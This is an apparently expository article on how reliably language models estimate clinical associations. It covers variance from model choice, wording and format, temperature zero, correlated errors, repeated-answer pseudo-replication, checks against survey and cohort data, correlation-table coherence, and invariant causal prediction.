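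Panda and colleagues also found that the first five facts caused the largest jump, and conclude that even a little irrelevant information matters. Some of that jump is probably noise. Two averages of five scores differ even if the profile is identical, typically by

√(2/5) × √(2/π) ≈ 0.50

standard deviations of a single score. If repeated scores for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 points, the measure would jump from 0 to about 5 points at the first comparison, even if the new facts had no effect. Scoring the original profile a second time would have shown how large this noise was. The growth between 5 and 50 facts can't be explained in this way.

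Some of the listed facts, such as exercise and relationship status, may be relevant because they can matter for mental health. Others are hard to justify as relevant. When the prompt included a request for each fact's contribution, some answers assigned +0.5 to having a driving licence and −0.5 to speaking two languages, with clinical-sounding reasons. These stated contributions may not reflect what changed the score.

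### When the model matters more than the patient

The studies so far mostly look at one or two sources of variation. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) measured several at once. It used 189 recorded interviews with people who had completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression for a total of 0 to 24, where 10 or more is a positive screen. Lin combined 11 open models with five instructions, three answer formats and other choices to make 880 ways of rating each interview, or "raters". Because every rater scored every interview, Lin could calculate how much of the variation in scores came from each source.

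| Source | Share of variance in symptom scores |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format in combination | 15.8% |
| Patient | 10.5% |
| Patient and model in combination | 8.1% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | about 22% |

The choice of model explained almost three times as much of the variation as stable differences between patients. Changes to the answer format affected the results even when they had no clinical meaning. In one format, A stood for "not at all" and D for "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed the share of patients who screened positive by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. The reversal changed the screening decision for a median of 20% of patients, while switching to a different model changed it for 35%.

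*Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) also showed effects of format. The order and labels of the options biased models' judgments of similarity, which triplet questions also ask for. Telling the models that the order and labels were random didn't reduce the bias.

A model's answers can change when it is compressed or run with different software. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B in compressed form with another software library, a median of 21% of its decisions changed. Alkaeed and colleagues found that compression raised the share of questions on which Llama 3.1 8B switched between right and wrong answers from 12% to 20% on one question set, but left it at 26% on the other. The model's name alone therefore doesn't fully describe what produced a study's results.

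Lin's figures overstate the problem for some associations. If one model rates every patient three points higher than another, many more patients will screen positive, but the correlation between the scores and, for example, hours of sleep will stay the same. Correlations change when models disagree about which patients are worse (the patient-by-model interaction). Both kinds of difference can affect an odds ratio based on a cut-off of 10.

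Lin also checked the association between gender and depression. On the questionnaire, women scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the 880 raters, 16% scored men higher on average, and 14% gave a statistically significant difference. A researcher using one of those raters would have reported a different relation from the same interviews.

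The models in this study had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning, so the best current models may vary less. Three of the five instructions also changed what should count as a symptom. For example, one told the model to score anything the patient hadn't mentioned as absent, which could reasonably change the score.

Across Lin's raters, agreement between rewordings correlated with accuracy at 0.71, probably because weak models tend to be both inconsistent and inaccurate. Shyr and colleagues found no link between consistency and accuracy, but they compared cases within one model, which may repeat the same mistake each time. Even across raters, consistency was of limited use. In 86 new interviews, Lin compared each model's most consistent configuration with a plain one fixed in advance, which used the questionnaire's own wording and answers from 0 to 3.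 The more consistent configuration was more accurate for only 5 of the 11 models. Poor agreement is therefore a good reason to distrust a rater, but good agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy.

### Why temperature zero doesn't make an answer reliable

According to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, setting the temperature to 0 greatly reduces the variation between repeats but doesn't remove it. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes an experiment by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. When the software did its calculations the same way regardless of how many requests it was handling, all 1,000 texts were identical. Gemini models ignore the temperature setting from version 3.6 Flash onward, according to Google's documentation, cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment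 with large language models* (2026).

Setting the temperature to 0 to make a model's answers repeatable hides its uncertainty. Suppose a researcher asks about an association in three wordings, and the model answers "higher" with probability 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, and otherwise "lower". At temperature 1, repeated answers to each wording split roughly evenly, which shows that the model favors neither answer strongly. At temperature 0, the first wording always gives "lower" and the other two always give "higher", so each answer looks certain and a small difference in probability between wordings produces opposite answers.

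*GYROval* quotes Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only move variance to where more repeats can't reduce it. For example, if the probability of "higher" were spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many wordings, its variance between wordings would be 1/12. At temperature 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4, three times as much. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling, has a similar drawback, because five runs are then five copies of one draw.

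### Why averaging doesn't remove shared error

If single answers are noisy, it seems natural to collect many and average them. How much this helps depends on whether the answers make the same mistakes. Let each answer's error have variance V, and let c be the correlation between the errors of any two answers. The sum of K errors contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances of size cV. Dividing by K² gives the error variance of the average:

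[KV + K(K − 1)cV] / K² = V × [c + (1 − c) / K]

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. With c = 0.95 and 20 answers, the share left is 0.95 + 0.05/20, or about 95%.

| Answers averaged | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 96% |
| 20 | 5% | 52.5% | 95.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 95.005% |

Averaging 20 answers whose errors have a correlation of c = 0.95 reduces the typical size of the error (the square root of its variance) by only about 2.4%. Correlations this high are realistic, since measured values range from 0.92 to 0.99 in work on using these associations in research.

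Repeating one question can't reveal c, because error shared by the answers doesn't affect their spread. A researcher can estimate c only by using many associations with known values to check whether two answers tend to be wrong in the same direction by similar amounts.

Changing the wording or the model can help more than repeating the same prompt, because some errors are specific to one wording or one model. Lin calculated how reliable an average depression score would be, on a scale where 1 means that another set of similar raters would give the same result.

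| Average over | Reliability of patients' ranking | Reliability of the score itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 instruction, 1 format | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 1 model, 5 instructions, 3 formats | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 11 models, 1 instruction, 1 format | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 11 models, 5 instructions, 3 formats | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Adding models helped much more than adding instructions and formats, but even the average over all of them explained only 53% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Lin also had each reasonably accurate rater select as many patients as the questionnaire did. Two raters disagreed on 18% of patients, while a rater and the questionnaire disagreed on 24%, as one would expect if the raters shared some errors. The questionnaire, which relies on patients' own reports, has errors too, so the models' errors may not account for the whole gap.

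### Repeats aren't extra patients

The same formula shows how much researchers overstate their sample size when they count repeated answers as if each came from a new patient. K repeated answers are equivalent to K / [1 + (K − 1) × ICC] independent answers.

Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, found a striking case. An earlier team had asked GPT-3.5 whether to accept 30 medical abstracts, each labelled in turn with 30 universities. They repeated each of the 900 combinations 250 times and analysed the 225,000 answers as if they were independent. The odds of acceptance were 1.04 times as high for a top university as for a middling one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.06. Gallo and colleagues found an ICC of 0.69, which makes 250 repeats worth

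250 / (1 + 249 × 0.69) ≈ 1.45

independent answers. When they allowed for the grouping, the odds ratio was 1.07 with an interval of 0.95 to 1.22, so there was no longer good evidence of bias.

Because the model starts afresh each time, its answers to a repeated prompt are sampled independently, so repeats are a good way to find out how it responds to that prompt. But the study was meant to apply to other abstracts and universities, and repeating a prompt doesn't add any of those to the sample.

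The same applies to patients. Suppose the clinic's doctors invent 20 patients and ask a model to score each one 50 times. With an ICC of 0.69, the 1,000 scores give about as much information about the average risk as 29 independent scores would. A confidence interval that treats them as 1,000 patients would be about six times too narrow. The simplest solution is to average the scores for each patient first and analyse the 20 averages. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between patients and between repeats separately, also works.

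### A test that would justify calling an association stable

Suppose the doctors want to know whether a model gives a stable association between crowded housing and chest infection. Before collecting answers, they should write down the population, the measure and how much variation they would accept. For example, they could ask for the marginal odds ratio among adults at the clinic. They might require that the association change direction in fewer than 5% of wordings and that the odds ratio stay within 25% of its average in 90% of wordings.

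Many wordings are needed to test whether a model keeps giving the same direction for an association when the question is reworded. If ten wordings all give the same direction, the true flip rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a flip rate of 5% or more at the same confidence takes 59 wordings with no flips, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This calculation assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of how people would ask, so they should include everyday language as well as clinical terms. A clinician should check that they all mean the same thing, and in particular that none asks for a partial effect.

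The doctors could put 60 wordings to four models from different developers. Each wording would run with and without a few irrelevant facts, and in two answer formats. One format would ask for the odds ratio and the other for the percentage infected in each kind of housing, from which the doctors can calculate it. Five repeats in separate conversations, at the temperature they intend to use later, would bring the total to

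60 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 4,800 answers

The test also needs questions whose answers should differ, because otherwise a model that called every association positive would pass. The doctors could swap the two kinds of housing, which should turn an odds ratio of 3 into 1/3. They could also add associations known to be negative and an invented characteristic that has nothing to do with infection.

To get a confidence interval for one model, the doctors could repeatedly draw wordings at random from the 60, with replacement, keeping the five repeats of each wording together, and see how much the average odds ratio varies. They should report separately the variation due to repeats, wording, irrelevant facts and format. They should also report each model's result separately, because four models are too few to represent models in general. If three models pass and the fourth reverses the direction of the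 association, the association is stable within each of those three models but not across all four.

A pass would apply only to the versions tested, so the doctors should rerun at least some of the prompts whenever they change the software or the provider updates a model. The test also wouldn't detect an error common to every wording and model. To find one, the doctors would need to compare the odds ratio with the clinic's own records.

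## Checking associations against clinical knowledge and patient data

The table lists five ways to check a model's associations against medical knowledge and patient data, roughly in order of how much the model has to get right to pass.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected direction | Associations that run the wrong way | Wrong sizes |
| Expert rating | Claims that contradict medical knowledge | Wrong sizes, and mistakes that experts share |
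| Size in published cohorts | Associations that are too strong or too weak | Conflicts between one pair and another |
| Joint coherence | Associations that can't all hold in one population | Sets that fit together but are false |
| Fit to a whole population | Wrong averages, spreads and group differences | Anything the survey leaves out or measures badly |

Suppose a model gives an odds ratio of 30 instead of 3 for crowding at the imaginary clinic. That value would pass the check on direction, and a doctor who knows only that crowding spreads infection might accept it too. The order of the checks isn't strict, though. A table of strong correlations can easily fail the test of joint coherence, but a table of zeros would pass it.

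### Direction

The largest test of whether models can predict the direction of an association used NHANES, the US health survey. In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai and colleagues calculated 115,056 partial correlations between exposures, such as chemicals and foods, and measured traits in 80,000 adults. They sampled 1,500 of these pairs. A third were statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, a third only after a looser one, and a third not at all. An OpenAI model then predicted the sign and size of each correlation and rated the strength of the evidence for it.

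| Pairs | Predicted sign matched the survey | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Model rated the evidence high (23 pairs) | 73% | 0.49 |
| Significant after the strict correction (500) | 65% | 0.25 |
| Significant only after the looser correction (500) | 43% | 0.09 |
| Model rated the evidence borderline (1,233) | 12% | about 0 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It is the safer column to read because guessing between two signs would normally match about half the time, so a match of 12% with a kappa near 0 suggests that the scoring allowed a third answer, such as no direction. The top row is based on only 23 signs, about 17 of them correct, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The predicted sizes had a rank correlation of just 0.21 with the real ones. As a control, Patel and colleagues scored the model on nonsense data, where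 it did no better than chance.

Getting the sign of a correlation right may take very little knowledge. The multiple sclerosis table that Kabus and colleagues obtained from triplet questions contains 28 correlations between eight measurements. Seven of the measurements rise as the disease gets worse, and the eighth, a test of thinking speed called the SDMT, falls. All 28 signs fit this pattern, but a rule that sicker patients do worse on everything would produce the same signs, and it contains no information about any particular pair.

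### Expert ratings

An expert can judge more than direction, such as whether a drug treats a condition or merely appears alongside it. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026), a language model labeled relations between diagnoses, drugs and procedures with terms such as "treats" and "risk factor for". Two clinicians then rated 50 of these relations from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). The average rating was 4.84, and the reported spreads imply that no relation averaged below 4.

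Even if all fifty sampled relations are correct, up to 5.8% of the model's labels could be wrong at 95% confidence, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. That figure assumes a random sample, but the researchers instead took five relations from each of the ten most common types. This left out contraindications, and Rayeed and colleagues found that models do much worse on those than on a drug's uses.

The pairs were also easy. The team had kept only those that occurred together in hospital records more often than expected by chance, and the prompt included the statistics. The audit therefore tests whether a model can name a relation that the data already support, not whether it can find one. This selection also almost guarantees that one of the ten labels, "co-occurs with", is correct for any pair.

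The label "no significant relation" had the lowest average, 4.40. Every pair with that label had passed a statistical test for association in the records, yet the clinicians mostly agreed that the pairs had no medical meaning. Both judgments can be right, because hospital records contain many associations of no medical interest. But a rating of medical meaning would mislead a researcher who wants to know what occurs together in those patients.

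The study reports no deliberately false relations among the 50, so nobody knows what scores the clinicians would have given them. Clinicians who rate 50 plausible statements in a row may start to agree with almost anything. Suppose they accept a share s of true relations and a share f of false ones. If they accept a share A of the model's relations, the share that is really correct is

t = (A − f) / (s − f)

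Take a case where they accept 96% of the model's relations and would accept 98% of true ones.

| False relations the clinicians would accept | Share of the model's relations that is correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 60% | 95% |
| 90% | 75% |

The researchers could estimate f by mixing in 50 false relations without telling the clinicians which ones were false. These would have to be believable, because even an inattentive clinician would reject the statement that hip replacement treats asthma. The researchers could make them by reversing the direction of a real relation or changing "treats" to "causes adverse event". To find out what the model leaves out, they could also choose a list of well-known relations in advance and check whether its output contains them.

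### Finding support after the result

Researchers sometimes check a model's answer themselves, without an expert, by citing papers that agree with it. This is weak evidence when they search for the papers after seeing the answer. Kabus and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between DLCO, which measures gas transfer, and total lung capacity (TLC), the amount of air in the lungs after a full breath in. They describe it as consistent with the known relation between gas transfer and structural lung damage, and add that the relation can vary. That relation is real, but emphysema, a common form of such damage, overinflates the lungs and destroys the surface where gas enters the blood. It should therefore raise lung capacity and lower gas transfer, which would make the correlation negative.

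The paper suggests that the correlations in multiple sclerosis are weak because the literature is sparser or more mixed. Strong correlations would presumably have counted as agreement with the literature, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the method. The paper also doesn't discuss its correlation of 0.55 between TLC and the airflow measure FEV1, although that value is hard to reconcile with the overinflation it cites elsewhere.

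A simple remedy is to write down the expected direction and a plausible range for each pair, with sources, before running the model. Another is to give a colleague a copy of the table with half the signs reversed and count how many of the reversed values they can find support for. Asking the model for references is not a good substitute, because Patel and colleagues could not verify 41% of the references their model gave.

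### Size in published cohorts

Comparing the COPD table with data from real patients requires two more definitions. FEV1/FVC is the share of a full breath that a person blows out in the first second, which is low when the airways are obstructed. RV/TLC is the share of the lungs' air that remains after breathing out completely, which is high when air is trapped. Chuang and Lin (2019), in *Investigating the relationships among lung function variables in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, measured all of these in 94 men with COPD at a hospital in Taiwan.

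| Pair | Model-implied | 94 men with COPD |
|---|---|---|
| FEV1 and FEV1/FVC | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| FEV1 and TLC | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| FEV1 and RV/TLC | −0.21 | −0.67 |
| FEV1 and DLCO | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| FEV1/FVC and TLC | −0.55 | −0.32 |
| FEV1/FVC and RV/TLC | −0.48 | −0.28 |
| FEV1/FVC and DLCO | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| DLCO and TLC | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| DLCO and RV/TLC | −0.16 | −0.43 |
| TLC and RV/TLC | 0.43 | 0.26 |

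Eight of the ten signs match, but the model-implied values are off by 0.38 on average, while predicting zero for every pair would be off by 0.36. The model-implied values do contain information about which pairs go together, since the two columns have a correlation of 0.70. The average error is large partly because two of the values for lung capacity are far off. The model-implied value for FEV1 and TLC is 0.55, while a 95% confidence interval around the men's correlation runs from about −0.31 to 0.10. For DLCO and TLC it is 0.75, while the interval runs from about −0.46 to −0.07.

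Chuang and Lin included only men who already had COPD. Correlations tend to be weaker in a group whose members are alike, so the choice of cohort could explain some of the gap between 0.72 and 0.34 for FEV1 and DLCO. Chuang and Lin also expressed most measurements as percentages of the value predicted for the person's age, sex and height, while the triplet prompts used z-scores from an unspecified population.

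*A Simple Measure to Assess Hyperinflation and Air Trapping* (Börekçi, Demir and colleagues, 2017) covers a broader group of 1,110 men and women who had visited a lung laboratory in Istanbul, fewer than half of whom had obstructed airways. FEV1/FVC correlated with RV/TLC at −0.63. The paper reports its correlation with TLC as 0.49 but describes it as negative, so a minus sign is probably missing. The model's values of −0.48 and −0.55 are fairly close to these. A researcher who compared only the FEV1/FVC values with only this cohort would conclude that the method works well.

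In multiple sclerosis, the clearest problem is the correlation between the EDSS, a standard disability scale, and the time a patient takes to walk 25 feet. The two should be closely related, because over much of its range the EDSS depends mainly on how far a patient can walk. Yet their correlation in the table is only 0.22, so each explains about 5% of the variation in the other. Walking time is more strongly correlated with the volume of damaged tissue on a brain scan (0.40). The correlation between this lesion volume and the SDMT, a test of thinking speed, is −0.16. Kabus and colleagues cite research that found a moderate association between lesions and thinking. A correlation usually has to reach about 0.3 to be called moderate, so the table's value has the right sign but may be only half the right size.

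### Joint coherence

Three correlations between the same three measurements limit one another. If A correlates with B at r_AB and B with C at r_BC, then the correlation between A and C must lie between

r_AB × r_BC − √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)]

and

r_AB × r_BC + √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)]

In the COPD table, FEV1 correlates with FEV1/FVC at 0.69 and with TLC at 0.55. The correlation between FEV1/FVC and TLC must therefore be within √((1 − 0.69²)(1 − 0.55²)) = 0.60 of the product of those two values, 0.38. That allows anything from −0.22 to 0.98, but the table gives −0.55, which is outside the range.

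To see why this is impossible, put each measurement on a scale with a variance of 1 and calculate FEV1 − FEV1/FVC − TLC for every patient. The variance of the result would be

3 − 2(0.69) − 2(0.55) + 2(−0.55) = −0.58

A variance can't be negative because it is an average of squared numbers, so no group of patients could have these three correlations.

The conflict is worse with gas transfer (DLCO), which correlates with FEV1/FVC at 0.67 and with TLC at 0.75. FEV1/FVC and TLC would then have to correlate at 0.01 or higher. Of the 84 sets of three measurements in the COPD table, four have correlations that cannot all hold together, and all four include TLC.

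Sampling error could cause a small violation, because each correlation comes from a separate set of answers, but these violations are too large. All three correlations in the FEV1 example would have to be wrong by about 0.10, and all three in the DLCO example by about 0.16, each in the direction that reduces the conflict. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.69 had a standard error of only about 0.025. The triplet method can underestimate correlations, but that doesn't explain the violations either, because stronger correlations with the same signs would conflict even more. A misprint is also unlikely, because the text of the paper repeats both the −0.55 and the 0.75. If Kabus and colleagues revise their estimates, the new table will need the same test.

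The formula doesn't show which value is wrong, but patient data support the −0.55, even though it looks like the odd one out. Reversing the signs of TLC's correlations with FEV1, DLCO and FEF25–75 (the airflow in the middle of a breath) makes all 84 sets possible. Chuang and Lin's figures also support reversing the signs for FEV1 and DLCO. *GOLD stage-specific phenotyping of emphysema and airway disease using quantitative computed tomography* compared lung function with scans across the stages of COPD, and found that lung volume on the scans correlated at −0.59 with FEV1 and at 0.86 with TLC. If both figures come from the same patients, the formula puts the correlation between FEV1 and TLC between −0.92 and −0.10, so it has to be negative.

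The answers for different pairs may describe different groups of people. In the general population, taller people have larger lungs and blow out more air, so FEV1 and TLC rise together. Among patients with COPD, those with the most obstructed airways often have the most overinflated lungs, so TLC rises as FEV1 falls. A triplet prompt mentions only two measurements at a time, and nothing in the method makes the answers for different pairs agree.

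This check can't detect errors when correlations are weak. Any three correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 are possible together, so every set of three in the multiple sclerosis table, where the largest value is 0.40, was certain to pass. Even if every set of three passes, the whole table may still be impossible. A table is possible only if it has no negative eigenvalues, and any statistics program can calculate the eigenvalues.

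### Fit to a whole population

A full population test compares everything, including the averages and group differences that a correlation table leaves out. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) reports one on simulated psychiatric patients. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 filled in questionnaires for people described by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each of the 120 combinations appeared as both a clinician's intake form and a first-person description, and each model assessed each version 30 times, giving 28,800 assessments. Under the prompt, the models had to answer according to what was statistically likely for that group in the US.

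Keough first checked individual simulated patients on the main questionnaire, the PHQ-8 depression scale. Under a rule from the standard US manual of psychiatric diagnosis, a patient who scores 10 or more in total should score at least 2 out of 3 on either low mood or loss of interest. Of the 9,590 simulated patients with such a total, 2.68% broke the rule. When Keough redrew each patient's eight answers at random, keeping the total and how common each answer was, 10.4% broke it. Overall, the models did much better than chance, but GLM-4.7 did not. Its patients broke the rule 6.24% of the time, compared with 6.12% when their answers were redrawn at random.

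The simulated population was much less realistic. Keough compared the simulated averages with NHANES, using only the simulated patients who were not transgender because the survey doesn't record gender identity. Every group's average was too high, with differences ranging from 2.8 points for high-income people to 5.5 for low-income people. Of these simulated patients, 18.2% reached the treatment threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

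In real data, about 77% of adults score 4 or less, and 0.6% score 20 or more. But 55% of the simulated scores fell between 5 and 9, and none of the 14,400 reached 20, although the real rate would give about 86. This narrow spread comes partly from the design, since a model given the same short description 30 times is unlikely to produce 30 different people. Keough therefore makes no claim about whether the models reproduce real variation between people.

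Differences between groups are associations too, and the models distorted these in several ways.

| Difference in average PHQ-8 score | US survey | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus white | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus white | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low minus high income | 2.02 | 4.75 |

The first two simulated differences are too small to distinguish from zero, so a researcher who used these patients to study racial disparities would find little or no gap in two cases where the survey shows one. The average for Black patients also combines results in opposite directions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini put them about 0.2 points above white patients, while Gemini 3 Flash put them 0.4 points below and GLM-4.7 0.6 points below. The larger difference for Asian patients could be due to chance.

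Adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each group wouldn't fix the data, because the correlations between symptoms also varied by group. They differed most between low and high incomes. Keough also fitted a standard statistical model in which all eight symptoms reflect a single underlying severity. The model's typical error in reproducing the correlations between symptoms was 0.04 for real adults and 0.09 to 0.13 for the simulated groups. The simulated correlations describe how a language model's answers vary between runs and descriptions, which is not quite the same as how symptoms vary between people. Across questionnaires, simulated depression correlated with anxiety at 0.79, somewhat above the 0.64 to 0.75 reported among depression, anxiety and physical symptoms in primary care. Simulated depression had zero correlation with alcohol use.

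The simulated patients also changed from one run to the next. Two runs with the same model and prompt put the patient in different severity categories 35% of the time with the intake form and 32% of the time with the first-person description. With the form, about a fifth of the pairs of runs fell on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. In a follow-up test of 48 combinations of model and patient group, setting the temperature to 0 reduced category changes from 32% to 13%. But in 15 of the 48 combinations, at least a fifth of the runs at the default temperature had fallen on each side of the treatment threshold, and temperature 0 hid most of that disagreement.

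### How far the survey can be trusted

The size of the inflation depends on how closely the survey matches the simulation. NHANES interviewers asked the questions aloud until 2020, and people tend to report fewer symptoms face to face than on a form. In the 2021–2023 survey, people answered by themselves, and the national average was 3.97, compared with 2.98 in Keough's main benchmark. Some of that rise may be a real increase in depression. The models' scores are still too high in every group when compared with the newer figures, but by about a point less.

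The prompt also called the person a patient, while NHANES surveys households. People who see a doctor are more depressed than average, so some of the excess may reflect a reasonable reading of the prompt. Keough estimates that primary care patients average between 4.6 and 5.6, compared with 7.0 for the simulated patients. That leaves an excess of 1.4 to 2.4 points, roughly half or less of the 4.0-point excess in the household comparison. The estimate is rough because no source publishes the average directly. In another study, patients starting antidepressants averaged about 12, well above the simulated scores.

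Even the largest error, 5.5 points for people on low incomes, came partly from a mismatch between the prompt and the benchmark. In the prompt, they were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, while the benchmark covered everyone with a low income. Matching both conditions reduced the error to 4.2 points, about the same as for other groups. A small difference in how a researcher defines the population can therefore look like a bias in the model.

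The comparisons between racial groups are more reliable, because an interviewer's effect cancels out if it is the same for both groups. It might not be, since some groups may be more reluctant than others to report symptoms to an interviewer. The changes between runs don't depend on the survey.

For some groups, there is no public data to compare the models' scores with. The models gave transgender women an average score of 10.1, against 7.4 for other women, and transgender men 9.9, against 6.6 for other men. The difference ranged from less than 1 point with GPT-4o mini to more than 6 with Gemini 3 Flash, so the models can't all be right. NHANES has never released data on gender identity. Another national survey included both a gender identity question and the PHQ-8 in 2022, but no released file contains both sets of answers.

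## From association to cause

An association can match patient data closely and still be a poor guide to treatment, because it doesn't show what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment. In an imaginary group of 200 patients with COPD, half have severe disease, and doctors prescribed home oxygen mainly to that half.

| Patients | Deaths with home oxygen | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
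| Milder disease | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Patients on home oxygen died almost twice as often as the others, so a model that associated home oxygen with death would be right. But among patients with similarly severe disease, those on oxygen died less often, so a doctor who withdrew it because of the overall figures could do harm. Severity is a confounder here because it affects both whether patients receive oxygen and whether they die. Researchers can adjust for severity only if someone recorded it.

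A correlation also has no direction. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a researcher measures only two variables, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" can fit the data equally well. Triplet estimates have the same limitation, because the method combines both versions of the question into one number.

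### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to look for causes by comparing several populations. The relation between an outcome and its complete set of direct causes should stay the same when anything else about the population changes. Other relations may shift. Suppose that smoking damages the lungs and the damage makes people breathless:

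damage = smoking + e₁

breathlessness = damage + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are random terms, each with a variance of 1. Regressing damage on smoking gives a slope of 1 in every population. Regressing damage on breathlessness gives a slope of V / (V + 1), where V is the variance of damage. In a town where smoking has a variance of 1, V is 2 and the slope is 0.67. In a town where smoking has a variance of 4, V is 5 and the slope is 0.83. Breathlessness predicts damage in both towns, but it cannot be the only direct cause, because the slope changes.

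The method has four steps:

1. Collect data on the target (the outcome) and the candidate causes in several environments, such as different hospitals.
2. List every set of candidates, including the empty set. Three candidates give eight sets.
3. For each set, predict the target from its members by regression, and test whether the slopes and the spread of the prediction errors are equal in all environments. For the empty set, test whether the target itself has the same average and spread everywhere.
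4. Keep the sets that pass, and report only the candidates that appear in all of them.

If {smoking} and {smoking, body weight} pass, the method reports smoking, because it is the only candidate in both sets. If {body weight} passes too, no candidate is in every passing set, so the method reports nothing.

With a 5% threshold, the true set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, every candidate common to all accepted sets belongs to it, so the risk of reporting a false cause is at most 5%. However, the method often finds no causes. With only one environment, for example, the empty set passes because there is nothing to compare. In the basic version, the guarantee also requires that no unmeasured variable influences both the candidates and the target, and that the differences between environments do not directly affect the target.

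### Populations that exist only in the prompt

Kabus and colleagues applied this method without any patients. Their environments were descriptions in the prompt, accompanied by average z-scores for three candidate causes.

| Population described for COPD | Smoking | Fine-particle pollution | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPD clinic, long history of smoking | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| City residents, polluted air, no significant smoking | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
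| Rural obesity clinic, clean air, no significant smoking | −0.5 | −0.8 | 1.5 |

For multiple sclerosis, they described three groups of patients at different stages of the disease. The candidates were two blood markers of nervous system damage, sNfL and sGFAP, and the volume of "black holes", areas on a brain scan where nerve fibres have been lost.

The team estimated the correlations in each described population with triplet questions, using 78,960 requests. They then calculated regression slopes from the correlations alone:

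β = R⁻¹r

R holds the correlations among the candidates in a set, and r holds their correlations with the target. For a set with one candidate, the slope is simply its correlation with the target, and the test statistic is

W = Σ (β_e − β̄)² / SE_e²

where β_e is the slope in environment e, SE_e is its standard error and β̄ is the weighted average slope. A large W gives a small p-value. Researchers usually treat a small p-value as a discovery, but here it eliminates a set. Five links remained after the team rejected every set with a p-value below 0.05.

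| Link | Accepted sets and their p-values | At a 0.10 threshold | At a 0.01 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (pack-years) → gas transfer (DLCO) | smoking 0.720 | stays | stays |
| Pollution (PM2.5) → total lung capacity (TLC) | pollution 0.052; pollution and smoking 0.061 | disappears | disappears |
| Body mass index → airway resistance (R5–R20) | body mass index 0.056 | disappears | disappears |
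| Black-hole volume → disability (EDSS) | black holes 0.579; with sGFAP 0.183; with sNfL 0.052 | stays | disappears |
| sGFAP → hand dexterity (9-hole peg test) | sGFAP 0.539 | stays | stays |

### How firm the five links are

The last two columns follow from the published p-values. At a threshold of 0.10, no set passes for lung capacity or airway resistance, so both links disappear. The 0.05 threshold also determined which candidate was selected. For airway resistance, body mass index alone passed (p = 0.056) and smoking alone failed (p = 0.048). For lung capacity, pollution passed (p = 0.052) and smoking failed (p = 0.038).

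With a threshold of 0.01, more sets pass, which removes three links but creates one. The set containing only sNfL has a p-value of 0.026 for walking time, and every other set for that target fails, so sNfL would count as a cause of slow walking.

Slightly larger standard errors would have much the same effect as a lower threshold. With one candidate and three environments, p = exp(−W/2). If every standard error grows by 5%, W shrinks by a factor of 1.05², and the p-value for smoking and lung capacity rises from 0.038 to just over 0.05. The two p-values of 0.048, for smoking with airway resistance and for sGFAP with disability, rise to 0.064. Each of these sets would then pass, and the pollution, body mass index and black-hole links would disappear. The true uncertainty is probably more than 5% larger, because the standard errors don't allow for the choice of wording.

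The two links that survive both changes of threshold have a different problem. If smoking is the only direct cause of gas transfer among the candidates, adding pollution to the regression should give pollution a slope of zero in every population and leave smoking's slope unchanged, so the pair should pass as well. Instead, the pair fails with a p-value below 0.0005. Adding a consequence of the target can make a set fail, but a patient's gas transfer doesn't affect outdoor air pollution. The same contradiction arises for hand dexterity, where sGFAP passes alone but every larger set containing it fails. Either the method's conditions don't hold or some of the correlations or standard errors are wrong.

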